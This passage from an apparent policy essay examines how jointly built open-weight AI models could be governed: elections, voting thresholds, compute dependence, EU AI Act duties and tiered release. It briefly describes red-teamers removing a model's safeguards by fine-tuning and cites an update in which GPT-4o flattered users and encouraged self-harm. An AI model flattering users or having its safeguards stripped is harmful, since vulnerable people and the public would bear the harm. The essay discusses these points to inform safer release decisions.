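Most of this evidence comes from the people who ran the projects. Eight of the nine people who wrote BigCode's governance card worked for ServiceNow or Hugging Face. Wolf, the general chair of BigScience, co-wrote *BigScience*. The account of Marin comes from its founders, staff and employer.

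Members of joint AI projects wrote the governance documents themselves, so they had good access to the facts but also reasons to leave out arguments that might embarrass colleagues or discourage future partners. BigCode's governance card explains how its steering committee could break a tie but doesn't mention a case in which it did. There may have been no such case, or it may not have seemed worth recording. Likewise, nobody could have learned from the Open Source Initiative's bylaws alone that its 2025 election would end in a petition.

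Akiki and colleagues are more candid than most, and admit that BigScience relied on Hugging Face, that its flexible goals hurt its planning, and that newcomers struggled to find their way around. These are coordination problems, though, and only a more serious disagreement among contributors would have tested how the project handled power.

The organisers also surveyed participants when BigScience ended. Respondents rated the project highly, and almost 70% said they would join a follow-up. When asked what should change, most wanted somewhat more steering, earlier access and more funding. This is mild evidence that they wanted clear direction more than a vote.

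But only 24 people answered, about 2% of those who had registered, and anyone who had left in frustration was unlikely to be among them. The organisers could trace direct contributions to the released work from 365 people. Many of the other 800 or more may only have been curious. Some may have done work that left no trace, or given up after losing an argument that none of the official accounts mention.

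## What interviews and platform records show about open-model projects

BigScience's published documents do not name anyone who could approve the release of BLOOM. Linåker and colleagues fill part of this gap with interviews. They report that Hugging Face's chief scientific officer had the final say at BigScience, that only Hugging Face dealt with the supercomputer's administrators, and that between 12 and 45 people worked on the project full-time.

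BigScience was still among the more open projects in the study. The researchers sorted the 14 projects into five types:

| Type | Examples | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| One company | Llama (Meta), SmolLM (Hugging Face) | The company's staff |
| One research institute | SEA-LION (AI Singapore), OLMo (Ai2) | The institute, with some influence from partners and donors |
| Several research organisations | OpenGPT-X (ten German organisations) | The partners, under a grant agreement |
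| Volunteers backed by a non-profit | Pythia (EleutherAI), Bielik (SpeakLeash), Aya (Cohere for AI) | A core group at the non-profit, though volunteers lead some of the work |
| Volunteers backed by a company | BLOOM (BigScience) | Working groups, with the company having the final say |

Aya, a project to build a model for 101 languages, probably came closest to community control. More than 3,000 people contributed, many of them speakers of languages that developers of earlier models had neglected. Contributors chose how much to do and whether to take on a leading role, but Cohere for AI, the non-profit arm of the AI company Cohere, set the structure, pace and deadlines.

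EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, lets volunteers start their own projects on its Discord chat server. When its staff are too busy, it sometimes asks a volunteer to lead an official project. But staff have the last word on its two most popular pieces of software ("We are the decision makers," its interviewee said), because a careless change could break the systems of other organisations that rely on them.

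SpeakLeash, a Polish foundation, has about 100 active members on Discord and another 3,500 who mostly just read. Members have built tools for collecting data and given more than 60,000 answers to a survey about toxic text. The founders make the critical decisions about training.

Linåker and colleagues describe no elections at any of these projects. Contributors gain influence by offering to run part of the work. A volunteer who organises the data for one language affects how the model handles that language more than most voters would in an election, but can't overrule the sponsor.

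The interviewee from EleutherAI also thought BigScience had suffered from being run by committee, because committees reach consensus slowly and a large project needs compromise more than agreement. This is one person's impression, and it may not apply to an elected committee, because a small council like Python's can vote, while BigScience's working groups tried to satisfy everyone affected. An interviewee from BigScience said that BigCode had learned to give more direction from the start.

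### Before and after release

Interviewees gave several reasons why so few outsiders take part in pre-training. Some developers treat their methods as trade secrets. Partners have to join early, because a late arrival can change which experiments the team needs to run. At AI Singapore, which belongs to a university, most outside contributions require a contract. The work is also highly specialised. SpeakLeash's interviewee said that few people in Poland could do it and that involving 300 people in training would be inefficient.

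Those are good reasons to keep the training team small, but they don't show that the team should make all the decisions. Three hundred people would get in each other's way if they all tried to run the training software, but they could still vote on which languages to include or what licence to use.

Post-training is mostly internal too. Hugging Face shared unfinished versions of SmolLM with start-ups and used their feedback before the final release, but it chose the testers. Outsiders therefore have little say in how a model responds to people.

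Meta's interviewee estimated that people had downloaded Llama models and their derivatives 650 million times and uploaded about 60,000 adapted versions. Members of the Aya community built a version called Maya without active help from the core team. These people control their own copies but have no say over the original or its successor. Others can't get a copy from the developer. For example, an interviewee from the Chinese company Ant Group could not apply for Llama's licence from mainland China.

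The researchers were struck by how little interviewees said about safety. This may be partly because the questions focused on collaboration. Either way, the interviews provide almost no evidence about how these projects would handle a serious dispute over whether a model is safe to release.

### Who supplies the computing time

Nearly every project needs processors that belong to someone else. BAAI, a research institute in Beijing, has enough of its own for post-training but needs partners for pre-training. Suppliers often have practical reasons to help. BigScience grew out of an invitation to Hugging Face to stress-test the French supercomputer Jean Zay. Cyfronet, a Polish computing centre, was building a new machine and approached SpeakLeash for demanding programs to test it.

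A funder's terms can settle part of the release decision in advance. Google gave the National Library of Norway a large amount of computing time on the sole condition that the research be open and published. OpenGPT-X trained its model Teuken-7B with 800,000 GPU hours of publicly funded computing, and the project's interviewee felt that taxpayers should get something back. If a funder requires publication, a later committee can't vote to keep the model private without breaking the agreement.

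Money also helps projects keep roles filled. Masakhane, a community that works on African languages, decided to hire a community manager because the volunteers who had done the job kept leaving when their lives or work changed.

The researchers interviewed 17 people from 14 projects, so they spoke to only one person from at least 11 of them. They started with some of the most downloaded models, added community projects they already knew, and recruited people by email and through personal networks. As a result, they heard from developers of successful projects who were willing to talk, and not from users or from volunteers who had quit after a dispute. Projects that ask companies for free computing time also have a reason not to criticise those companies. One of the four researchers works for Hugging Face, as did two of the interviewees. The study is good evidence that these arrangements exist,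 but it can't show how common they are or whether contributors find them fair.

### Six weeks of activity

Records from Hugging Face's website cover far more people than interviews do, but in much less depth. In *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models*, Choksi, Mandel and Benthall (2025) examined whether a model can hold a community together as a software project does. They collected every public comment and proposed change made on 1,122,334 models between May 2022 and December 2024.

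Only 8.5% of the models had any such activity. Those that did had an average of two participants, and the activity lasted an average of 43 days.

The 43-day average is probably too low because many models had only just appeared when the records stopped. The last three months of the data had about 15 times as many new models as the first three. But even among models with at least 100 days of activity, the numbers of comments and participants fell steeply in the first 50 days and then stayed low.

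To measure the decline, Choksi and colleagues used Kendall's τ, which compares every pair of weeks and checks whether activity was higher or lower in the later one:

τ = (pairs that rise − pairs that fall) / all pairs

Suppose a model gets 40, 20, 25 and 5 comments in four successive weeks. Comments rise in one of the six pairs of weeks (from 20 to 25) and fall in the other five, so Kendall's τ is (1 − 5)/6, or about −0.67. A steady rise gives a τ of 1 and a steady fall gives −1.

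Models with more than 100 participants generally scored below −0.3, while smaller communities declined less clearly. The researchers contrast this with software, where popular projects tend to last longer. Part of the difference between large and small communities may be an artefact, because a few scattered comments rarely form a clear trend. The result is solid evidence that large model communities shrink, but weaker evidence that size causes the decline.

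Users mostly move on to newer models. Among people who use MLX, Apple's software for running models on Apple chips, activity jumps from one release to the next. The researchers call such groups nomadic and found the same pattern for models used in art, finance and role-playing. They write that the equivalent in software would be a hostile fork every 50 days. Comments across the whole site grew almost ninefold over the same period, so people were losing interest in particular models rather than in open models generally.

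Outsiders also have little to work on once a model is finished. Developers of a program can keep improving the same code, but a model's creators usually put their computing time into a new model instead of updating the old one. In most comments, people therefore ask for help, better documentation or access, and most proposed changes are to the documentation.

Some models do attract long-lasting activity. The researchers ranked models by adding up each week's distinct participants, so ten people who return every week for ten weeks count as 100, while fifty who come for a single week count as 50. Geneformer, a model that analyses gene activity, ranked near the top. Outsiders proposed substantial technical changes to it, and its maintainer answered their requests for code and data. Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, also ranked highly, but one Hugging Face employee wrote 29% of the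 comments. Long-lasting activity can therefore come from good technical support as well as from a community that might govern itself.

Hugging Face (2026) also gives an average of about six weeks in a later report on its own platform, but it took the figure from this study, so the report isn't independent confirmation. The company adds that communities devoted to a particular field or language often last longer.

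The records also leave out much of the work that would matter most in an election. EleutherAI's contributors mainly talk on Discord and use Hugging Face to store finished models. Other teams work on GitHub or in private chat groups. The 43-day figure therefore better reflects how long users discuss a model than how long developers work on one.

### A few models get nearly all the downloads

Earlier research cited by Linåker and colleagues found that 1% of models on Hugging Face accounted for 99% of downloads. By August 2026 the site had 2.96 million public models, and 1.5% of them (about 44,000) accounted for 99.2% of downloads, according to theCUBE Research, an analyst firm. *Open-source AI ecosystem in 2026* (news.baeke.info, 2026) says the figures come from Hugging Face's own mid-year analysis.

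*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that 2,875 models, about 0.15% of the total, accounted for 49.6% of downloads between June 2020 and August 2025. Hugging Face gives the same share for just 200 models. This is probably a misreading, since the paper took the top 200 models for each of 265 weeks, and those lists together contained 2,875 different models.

The concentration of downloads fell from late 2022, when hobbyists began adapting the image generator Stable Diffusion, and rose again in 2025 with the success of the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. Companies' share of downloads fell from 69% in 2022 and earlier to 37% in 2025, while individual users' share rose from 17% to 39%.

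Hardly anyone uses most models, so the question of elections never arises for them. But projects can't use download counts to decide who should vote, because many downloads are automatic. For example, tests for vLLM, a program for running models, repeatedly download a small, old model that few people use for anything else. Longpre and colleagues reduced this problem by counting one download per user per day and, for some results, ignoring models more than a year old.

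The download records point to one group with a longer-term interest, developers who specialise in repackaging other people's models, for instance by shrinking them to fit on ordinary computers. Three such groups accounted for over 22% of downloads of models created in the year to August 2025. These developers work with one model after another, and a change of licence or file format affects them directly. A joint project could reasonably give them a representative, even if they never contributed to the original training.

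### Who would be on the voter roll

When people participate only briefly, it is hard to decide who should vote. In a hypothetical project, 30 developers release a model in March. A thousand other people comment on it that spring, but only 50 of them are still active in December, when the project elects a committee.

If everyone who commented during the year can vote, visitors outnumber developers by more than 30 to one, though nearly all the visitors have left. Turnout would probably be very low, so a small organised group could decide the result. OpenInfra's rule that voters must join about six months before an election would not exclude the visitors, because they arrived nine months before the vote. Python's rule would not exclude them either, because its members stay on the roll for two years after they stop contributing.

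If the project limits the vote to the developers and the 50 people who stayed, there are 80 voters, and a candidate needs 41 votes for a majority. If all 30 developers work for the same organisation and vote together, they need only 11 more votes. Limiting the vote this way excludes people who have moved on, who make up most of a broader electorate, but it can easily leave the sponsor in control.

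Python doesn't give its users a vote, so the rapid turnover of Hugging Face commenters doesn't show that a model's developers couldn't elect a committee. A different problem in the interviews is that the people who train a model often belong to one small team. An election among SpeakLeash's training team would be little more than staff choosing their managers. OpenGPT-X looks more promising because its developers came from ten organisations, but its grant agreement had already assigned each partner a role.

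A project could also keep the same electorate across a series of models, so that someone who prepared data for the first model could vote on the plans for the second. This would work only if the project had funding for a second model and enough ongoing work to keep people involved between releases.

### Tools, datasets and test suites

One existing example of that lasting work is EleutherAI's LM Evaluation Harness, which runs the same tests on many different models. A researcher who adds a test can use it on all of them, and it will still be useful for next year's models. Hugging Face used the software to build a public ranking of open models.

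EleutherAI's training software, GPT-NeoX, has also outlasted individual models. The company SynthLabs added post-training features for its own use, then contributed them to the public version. Intel and AMD contributed so that the software would run well on their chips. Volunteers contribute less often to code this difficult. Two added support for a major model architecture, but EleutherAI's interviewee called such contributions rare because they take a huge amount of work and often bring the volunteer no direct benefit.

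Building datasets takes other skills, so more people can help. After Hugging Face released the multilingual dataset FineWeb 2, people with no background in machine learning helped judge the quality of text in their own languages. An initiative to collect Arabic text worked alongside BigScience and continued after that project's main work ended. Still, the interviewee from the National Library of Norway said that everybody wants to train models and nobody wants to do the data work. Developers of training software split their effort among several competing programs.

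These examples suggest that tools and datasets keep contributors longer than models do, but Linåker and colleagues did not measure how long anyone stayed. Researchers could check by counting how many people who contributed to the LM Evaluation Harness in one year were still contributing the next.

Even if many contributors return, their work doesn't currently earn them a vote. EleutherAI's staff insist on making the final decisions about two pieces of software, the LM Evaluation Harness and GPT-NeoX. A joint project could instead let regular contributors elect the committee in charge of its tools. The same people could also advise on whether a new model's test results are good enough for release, since they know what the tests can miss.

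## Arguments for and against transferring the design to large models

In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin argued that people who share a pasture will ruin it. Each herder keeps all the profit from an extra cow but bears only part of the damage, so everyone adds too many. Many readers concluded that only private owners or the state could protect a shared resource. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that their users had governed successfully for generations, in some cases for centuries, and in 1990 listed eight principles that these lasting institutions tended to share. Open-source foundations resemble these institutions in some ways, and *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) applies the principles to AI.

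An elected committee would satisfy some of them much better than others:

| Ostrom's principle | What an elected committee adds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the resource and its users | A list of voters | Who uses a model once its weights are public |
| Rules that suit local conditions and match benefits to contributions | Little | How much computing, data or work each partner owes |
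| A say in the rules for the people they affect | Contributors choose the rule-makers | People outside the project |
| Monitoring by users, or by people who answer to them | Voters can replace a secretive committee | Access to training records and test results |
| Penalties that start small and grow | Power to warn, suspend or expel members | Strangers who break the licence |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | A final ruling on ordinary disputes | Complaints about the committee itself |
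| Outside authorities that respect the users' right to organise | Little | Legal status, and the demands of funders |
| Several layers of organisation, for large systems | A body to coordinate the working groups | Relations with funders and regulators |

Garrido-Merchán rates BLOOM, BigScience's model, as strong on boundaries, monitoring and giving people a say in the rules. AI projects are generally weakest on graduated penalties, because most can do little except exclude a partner that takes without contributing. These ratings are one researcher's judgment, and BLOOM's seems generous. Participants could only advise, and Linåker and colleagues found in interviews that Hugging Face's chief scientific officer had the final say.

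Garrido-Merchán also argues that projects last longer if they share several of the things AI depends on, such as data, computing power and models. If a project shares only the weights, whoever owns the computers still controls the next model. The reasoning is plausible, but it's too early to call any of these projects durable. Some of the irrigation systems Ostrom studied had survived for centuries, whereas BigScience finished after a year and a half.

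A model also differs from a pasture in that another download takes nothing away from existing users. Garrido-Merchán answers that the work of hosting, documenting and maintaining a model can still run short. That is true, and processor hours are limited too. Ostrom's principles are therefore a good guide to dividing a training budget. They are less helpful for deciding on release, because the main danger is that someone outside the community that made the rules will use the model to harm another outsider.

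### Weights that nobody can recall

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT. Outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI went back to the old one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) points out that OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, because it had published the weights. People were downloading that model over three million times a month, and OpenAI had no reliable way to stop them from using or sharing their copies.

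Elections mostly correct mistakes afterwards, but no later committee can withdraw a model from everyone who has downloaded it.

Built-in safeguards don't solve this, because anyone with the weights can remove them by training the model further. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, cites research in which further training on as few as ten unrelated examples defeated some of the best methods for making a model "forget" dangerous knowledge. Removing dangerous text before pre-training seems to work better, although Casper and colleagues note that one attempt at this was ineffective for gpt-oss. A committee that wants this filtering has to choose it months before anyone votes on release.

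The best reply to the objection that released weights can't be recalled is that this is true whoever decides to release them, including a chief executive. Software releases aren't completely reversible either, since old versions with security holes stay in circulation. But most software users want the repaired version, while someone who misuses a model wants to keep the version that allows the misuse.

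Publishing a model's weights adds little risk if people can already get the same abilities elsewhere. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) observe in *Beyond the Binary* that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. A committee's caution may therefore achieve much more with a model that is ahead of its rivals than with an ordinary one.

A stricter voting rule can at least make the irreversible mistake less likely. Suppose that each of seven committee members has a 30% chance of misjudging whether a model is safe, and that their mistakes are independent:

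| Votes needed to publish | Chance of publishing a dangerous model | Chance of holding back a safe one |
|---|---|---|
| One person decides alone | 30% | 30% |
| Four of seven | 13% | 13% |
| Five of seven | 3% | 35% |

Requiring a fifth vote blocks many more safe models, but the committee can reconsider those later. Real committees would probably do worse than this, because members who read the same test report tend to make the same mistakes. Voting repeatedly on the same model also weakens the protection. If members judged a dangerous model afresh each time, five attempts would raise the chance of publishing it to about 14%, so any repeat vote should require new evidence.

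### Forks without the processors

Contributors who leave a model project can copy its published weights as easily as code and adapt them fairly cheaply, but training the next model from scratch takes processors, which they can't copy. Valkey's developers released their fork of Redis eight days after Redis changed its licence. A group that left Marin with all its code, data and weights would still need nearly 1.5 million chip hours to repeat Marin's largest planned training run.

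Fogel thought the possibility of a fork restrains open-source leaders, but this restraint is weaker for large models. Garrido-Merchán makes a similar point about models that developers call open despite training them on undisclosed data and private computers. Outsiders get the finished model but not the means to make or challenge the next one.

One could argue that elections matter more when contributors can't easily leave, because they then need more influence inside the project and voting is one way to get it. I find this convincing as a reason to want elections, but it doesn't show that they would work. Leaders also have less reason to respect an unwelcome result when they know contributors can't easily leave.

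Contributors may not be able to fork the model before its release. An open-source project usually publishes its code throughout development, while a model's unfinished weights may be stored on one partner's computers without a public licence. The project could give every partner a copy of each snapshot, but then any partner could publish the model without a vote. The right to leave with a copy therefore conflicts with collective control over release. A reasonable compromise would be to share code and data recipes during development, and the weights only after a vote to publish them.

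### When the computing supplier walks out

Elections depend on the losers accepting the result, but a compute provider that loses a vote can stop supplying processors instead. Garrido-Merchán notes that computing power is easy to measure and to deny, so its owners can exclude people more easily than the owners of most other model inputs can. BigScience limited its supercomputer provider's veto to the use of the machine, but such a limit can't oblige a provider to support a later project.

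Software projects also depend on companies that could leave. Meta's employees, for example, made about 71% of PyTorch's code contributions. If they had all stopped, other contributors could have kept working on the existing code, but an AI project that loses its processors halfway through training may have only an unfinished model.

Contracts can reduce this danger. The provider could commit enough computing hours for the whole run and agree to end the contract early only for a few listed reasons. The project could also store encrypted snapshots elsewhere so that another supplier could take over. Switching suppliers is possible but takes a lot of work. Marin had to move its entire training system from Google's chips to Nvidia's.

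The best time to agree on these terms is before training starts. The provider can still refuse to take part then, but it has to do so openly, and the other partners haven't yet spent months on the work. Once the other partners have the weights, the provider can only threaten to stay out of the next model.

Public supercomputers reduce researchers' dependence on companies but don't necessarily give them control. Garrido-Merchán points out that under the plan for the US National AI Research Resource, administrators decide who is eligible and how much computing they get. An official can therefore end a project by rejecting an application, just as a company can by withdrawing.

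### People without a vote

Suppose an employer uses a jointly built model to sort job applications, and the model gives lower scores to people who write in a regional dialect. The applicants have a strong interest in how the project tests its models, but almost none of them will have contributed to the project. The developers might elect their committee fairly and still never discuss the problem.

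Smith, Patel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* that the creators and other contributors decide which values go into an open model, and that limited access to computing narrows who can take part. They brought together leaders from several professions to discuss what responsible openness would involve. Participants disagreed about whether openness was a goal in itself or a means, and whether it should be mandatory or conditional. If even invited experts disagree, contributors can't assume their own views match the public's.

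Letting everyone affected vote is hardly practical, since a popular model could affect almost anyone. Python's users don't elect its council, and many people consider that acceptable. The comparison works less well for AI because Python's users at least choose the language, or work for someone who does, while a job applicant may not even know that a model was involved in the hiring decision.

Specific rights can help people whose data is used to train a model more than a vote would. BigCode let programmers withdraw their code regardless of what the project's participants wanted. Garrido-Merchán describes a broader right in the CARE principles for Indigenous data, which give a people collective authority over data about itself. A joint project could give an organisation of a language's speakers the right to refuse the use of their recordings.

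Complaints procedures cover harms that people discover later. In the EU, companies that build systems on a general-purpose model can complain about its provider through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). That channel would not help the job applicant, so a joint project should run its own procedure, open to outsiders.

### Findings too dangerous to publish

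To find out how dangerous an open model could become, testers have to attack it as a criminal might. Tse and colleagues recommend giving testers the weights so that they can try to remove the safeguards and get as much dangerous help from the model as possible. If they succeed, they have a dangerous version of the model and instructions for making one. Publishing those instructions would help voters judge the committee's decision but would also help anyone who wanted to misuse the model.

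When someone reports a serious security hole in an open-source project, a small team usually fixes it privately before publishing the details. This secrecy is compatible with elections because it is temporary, so everyone can eventually judge how the team behaved. With a published model, no fix reaches every copy, so some details may have to stay secret for years.

The committee could still publish its conclusion, the general kind of test, who carried it out and how each member voted, leaving out only the steps that would help an attacker. It can give regulators more detail. Under the EU's AI Act, authorities must keep the documentation they receive from model providers confidential, according to the European Commission's *Article 53*, the official text of the providers' duties.

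Leaders can also use safety as an excuse to hide embarrassing information. The Open Source Initiative's refusal to publish its full vote count raised suspicion even without proof of wrongdoing. At least two people outside the committee should therefore read the full findings and state publicly whether the withheld parts needed to be secret.

### Someone has to be the legal provider

The AI Act puts duties on a model's "provider", broadly the person or organisation that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. A seven-member board that contributors elect from several institutions isn't automatically an organisation that can take on those duties. When a consortium develops a model, the provider is normally either the consortium or its coordinator, depending on the circumstances and the partners' contracts, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's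 *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025). OpenEuroLLM's coordinator is Charles University.

Providers of general-purpose models have to:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities
- give documentation to companies that build on the model
- have a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the training data

Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from both documentation duties, but not from the duties on copyright and training data. They lose the exemption if the model has "systemic risk", which the law presumes once training has taken more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that providers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model's security.

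Some joint projects may be close to that threshold. If each of the 768 chips in Marin's plan performed an assumed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second for 80 days, the total would be about 5.3 × 10²⁴ operations, just over half the threshold. Doubling the computation would put the project over it, even if its contributors had not agreed to the extra duties.

A committee's vote on a licence can also change the provider's obligations. A ban on commercial use, which was BigScience's first idea, would remove the model's open-source exemption, but reasonable and proportionate restrictions on high-risk uses may be compatible with it. Contributors could vote for a stricter licence for ethical reasons and leave the coordinator with more paperwork.

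Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers that break these rules. It can also ask them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model under Article 93 of the AI Act. A provider could remove its own download page but not retrieve the copies on other people's computers. Few universities would accept that liability if a committee they don't control could publish a model in their name.

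Open-source foundations offer a partial answer by separating the board that carries legal responsibility from the committee that settles technical questions. An AI project could let its coordinator refuse an unlawful decision if it publishes its reasons and an independent lawyer reviews them. This power should cover only legal problems, or the coordinator could use it to block decisions it merely disagrees with.

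Alternatively, the project could become a legal entity with an elected board of directors, like the Python and Apache foundations. The directors whom contributors elect would then have the legal duties as well as the power. They would need insurance and professional advice, and some good candidates might decide not to run. The Commission's guidelines on who counts as a provider aren't legally binding, so a project should settle the question with a lawyer before training.

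### An invented consortium

Suppose five institutions train a model with 10 million processor hours. Company A supplies six million, and universities B and C and research institutes D and E supply one million each. Their contributors elect a committee of seven, with at most two members from the same employer. A and B win two seats each, and C, D and E win one each. Company A therefore supplies 60% of the computing but holds only 29% of the seats. If votes were proportional to computing hours, A could win any simple majority vote alone.

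When the model is ready, testers find that a skilled user could remove its safeguards and get help breaking into computer networks. They disagree about whether it helps more than models that anyone can already download. Company A wants to withhold the model. Its concern may be sincere, but it would also like to sell access. Its two members and the member from E vote against publication, and the four members from B, C and D vote in favour.

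The first row of this table is that vote. The others show what would happen if E changed sides, or if A and two other members wanted to publish while three opposed it:

| Vote | Simple majority (4 of 7) | Two-thirds rule (5 of 7) | Simple majority, with a veto for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–3 to publish, A against | Published | Held back | Held back |
| 5–2 to publish, A against | Published | Published | Held back |
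| 4–3 to publish, A in favour | Published | Held back | Published |

(In the last row, one member abstaining or absent would not fit the seven votes, so A's two members need two others.)

With a simple majority, B, C and D can publish the model. With the two-thirds rule, A and E can block publication because three votes are enough. With the veto, A can block it even if E changes sides. The veto is a weak safety measure because, as the last row shows, it doesn't help three worried members from other institutions when A wants to publish. Under a two-thirds rule, any three members can block publication, whichever institutions employ them.

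The written rule may not decide the outcome, however. Suppose A loses under the simple majority rule and announces that it won't contribute to the next model, which would leave the other four with only four million hours. If C's member then asks for another vote and switches sides to save the partnership, A wins 4–3 without a veto. A contract that committed A's hours to the next model, or required a year's notice, would weaken this threat.

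Company A may also be the only partner with the weights. The project could keep an encrypted copy elsewhere and split the key among the committee so that any five members together can open it. This would match the two-thirds rule, and A could no longer block a release by withholding the weights. The shared key would not stop A from publishing or using the model without permission, since its engineers could still read the weights on their own machines.

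The two-thirds rule also has a drawback, because A needs only one ally to block a safe model indefinitely. Members who vote against release should have to name the evidence that would change their minds. Outside testers could then look for that evidence, and the committee would vote again by a fixed date.

### Appointed trustees

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose trustees elect a majority of the company's directors. The trustees have no direct financial stake in the company and don't have to campaign for their seats, so they may find it easier than an elected committee to resist a popular but risky release.

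Trustees are hard to hold accountable. Under the design Anthropic announced in 2023, the trustees choose their own successors. They also choose directors instead of ruling on each release, so they influence a particular model only indirectly. A joint project could give its trustees a narrower and more direct power, such as delaying a release for 60 days.

Contributors could elect a minority of the trustees, or confirm each appointment by a vote. Either would give contributors some influence over the trustees, who otherwise answer mainly to each other. But if contributors elected all the trustees every year, the trustees would have the same reasons as the committee to avoid unpopular decisions.

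### Randomly selected panels

A randomly selected panel would better address the problem of people without a vote. Organisers invite members of the public by lottery, pay them for their time and let them question experts before they make recommendations. Ireland used an assembly of 99 randomly selected citizens to consider its abortion law before the 2018 referendum. Companies would find such a panel harder to pack than an open electorate, because people can't volunteer for it.

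Random selection doesn't guarantee that every affected group has a member on the panel. If 1% of a population speaks a minority language, a random panel of 100 has about a 37% chance of including none of its speakers. Organisers can reserve places, but then they have to decide which groups count. They also choose the experts and the questions. An international project has no obvious population to draw from.

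A panel that meets for a few weekends could usefully decide what level of risk is acceptable, or which uses a licence should forbid, but it could not supervise months of training. An elected committee could do that, and voters could hold it responsible for how it used the panel's advice. The committee should have to explain publicly why it rejected a recommendation, as at the PHP Foundation.

### Outside safety reviewers

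Reviewers from fields such as biology or computer security can supply knowledge that contributors and a random panel may lack. They would judge only whether a model is dangerous, unlike the council of outsiders that Python's developers rejected. Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive testing, including outside audits, for open models that would exceed the best closed ones.

It is hard to keep reviewers independent, because a project that hires and pays them can replace them with more lenient ones. Reviewers may also be too cautious, since people will blame them for a disaster but rarely for delaying a useful model. Their expertise lets them estimate how much a model would help an attacker, but whether the benefits justify that risk is partly a question of values.

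The elected committee could appoint reviewers by a two-thirds vote, for fixed terms that don't coincide with its own, and would not be able to dismiss them over an unwelcome finding. The reviewers would report on the danger, and the committee would have to defend its decision to the voters.

### Release in tiers

A project has options between publishing a model's weights and withholding the model entirely. Özcan and colleagues propose making a model more open only as its developers demonstrate that it is safe. Tse and colleagues describe three zones. In the green zone, developers can release the model openly straight away. In the yellow zone, they release it in stages or restrict access, for example to approved researchers or users of an online service. In the red zone, they suspend the release.

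The guide's example of a staged release is GLM-5.3. Security partners first tested the model under controlled conditions, and access then widened. Z.AI published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. The example is evidence that a developer can work this way, but it is not an independent assessment of how well the release went, because Z.AI made the model and co-wrote the guide.

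Tiers give a committee time to learn from limited use while it can still change its decision, but someone has to decide which tier a model belongs in. Tse and colleagues consider where people might use the model, who might misuse it, what it could do after tampering and how well society could cope. They recommend an overall judgment instead of a formula, so two careful groups could put the same model in different tiers.

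Contributors could vote on the definitions of the tiers before training, when nobody yet knows which side the definitions will favour. An elected committee could then apply them, with a two-thirds vote required for any move that makes the weights public. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up over several releases, even if each looks acceptable. Members who serve for a year might see only one of those releases, so each committee should leave its successor a written estimate of the total risk so far.
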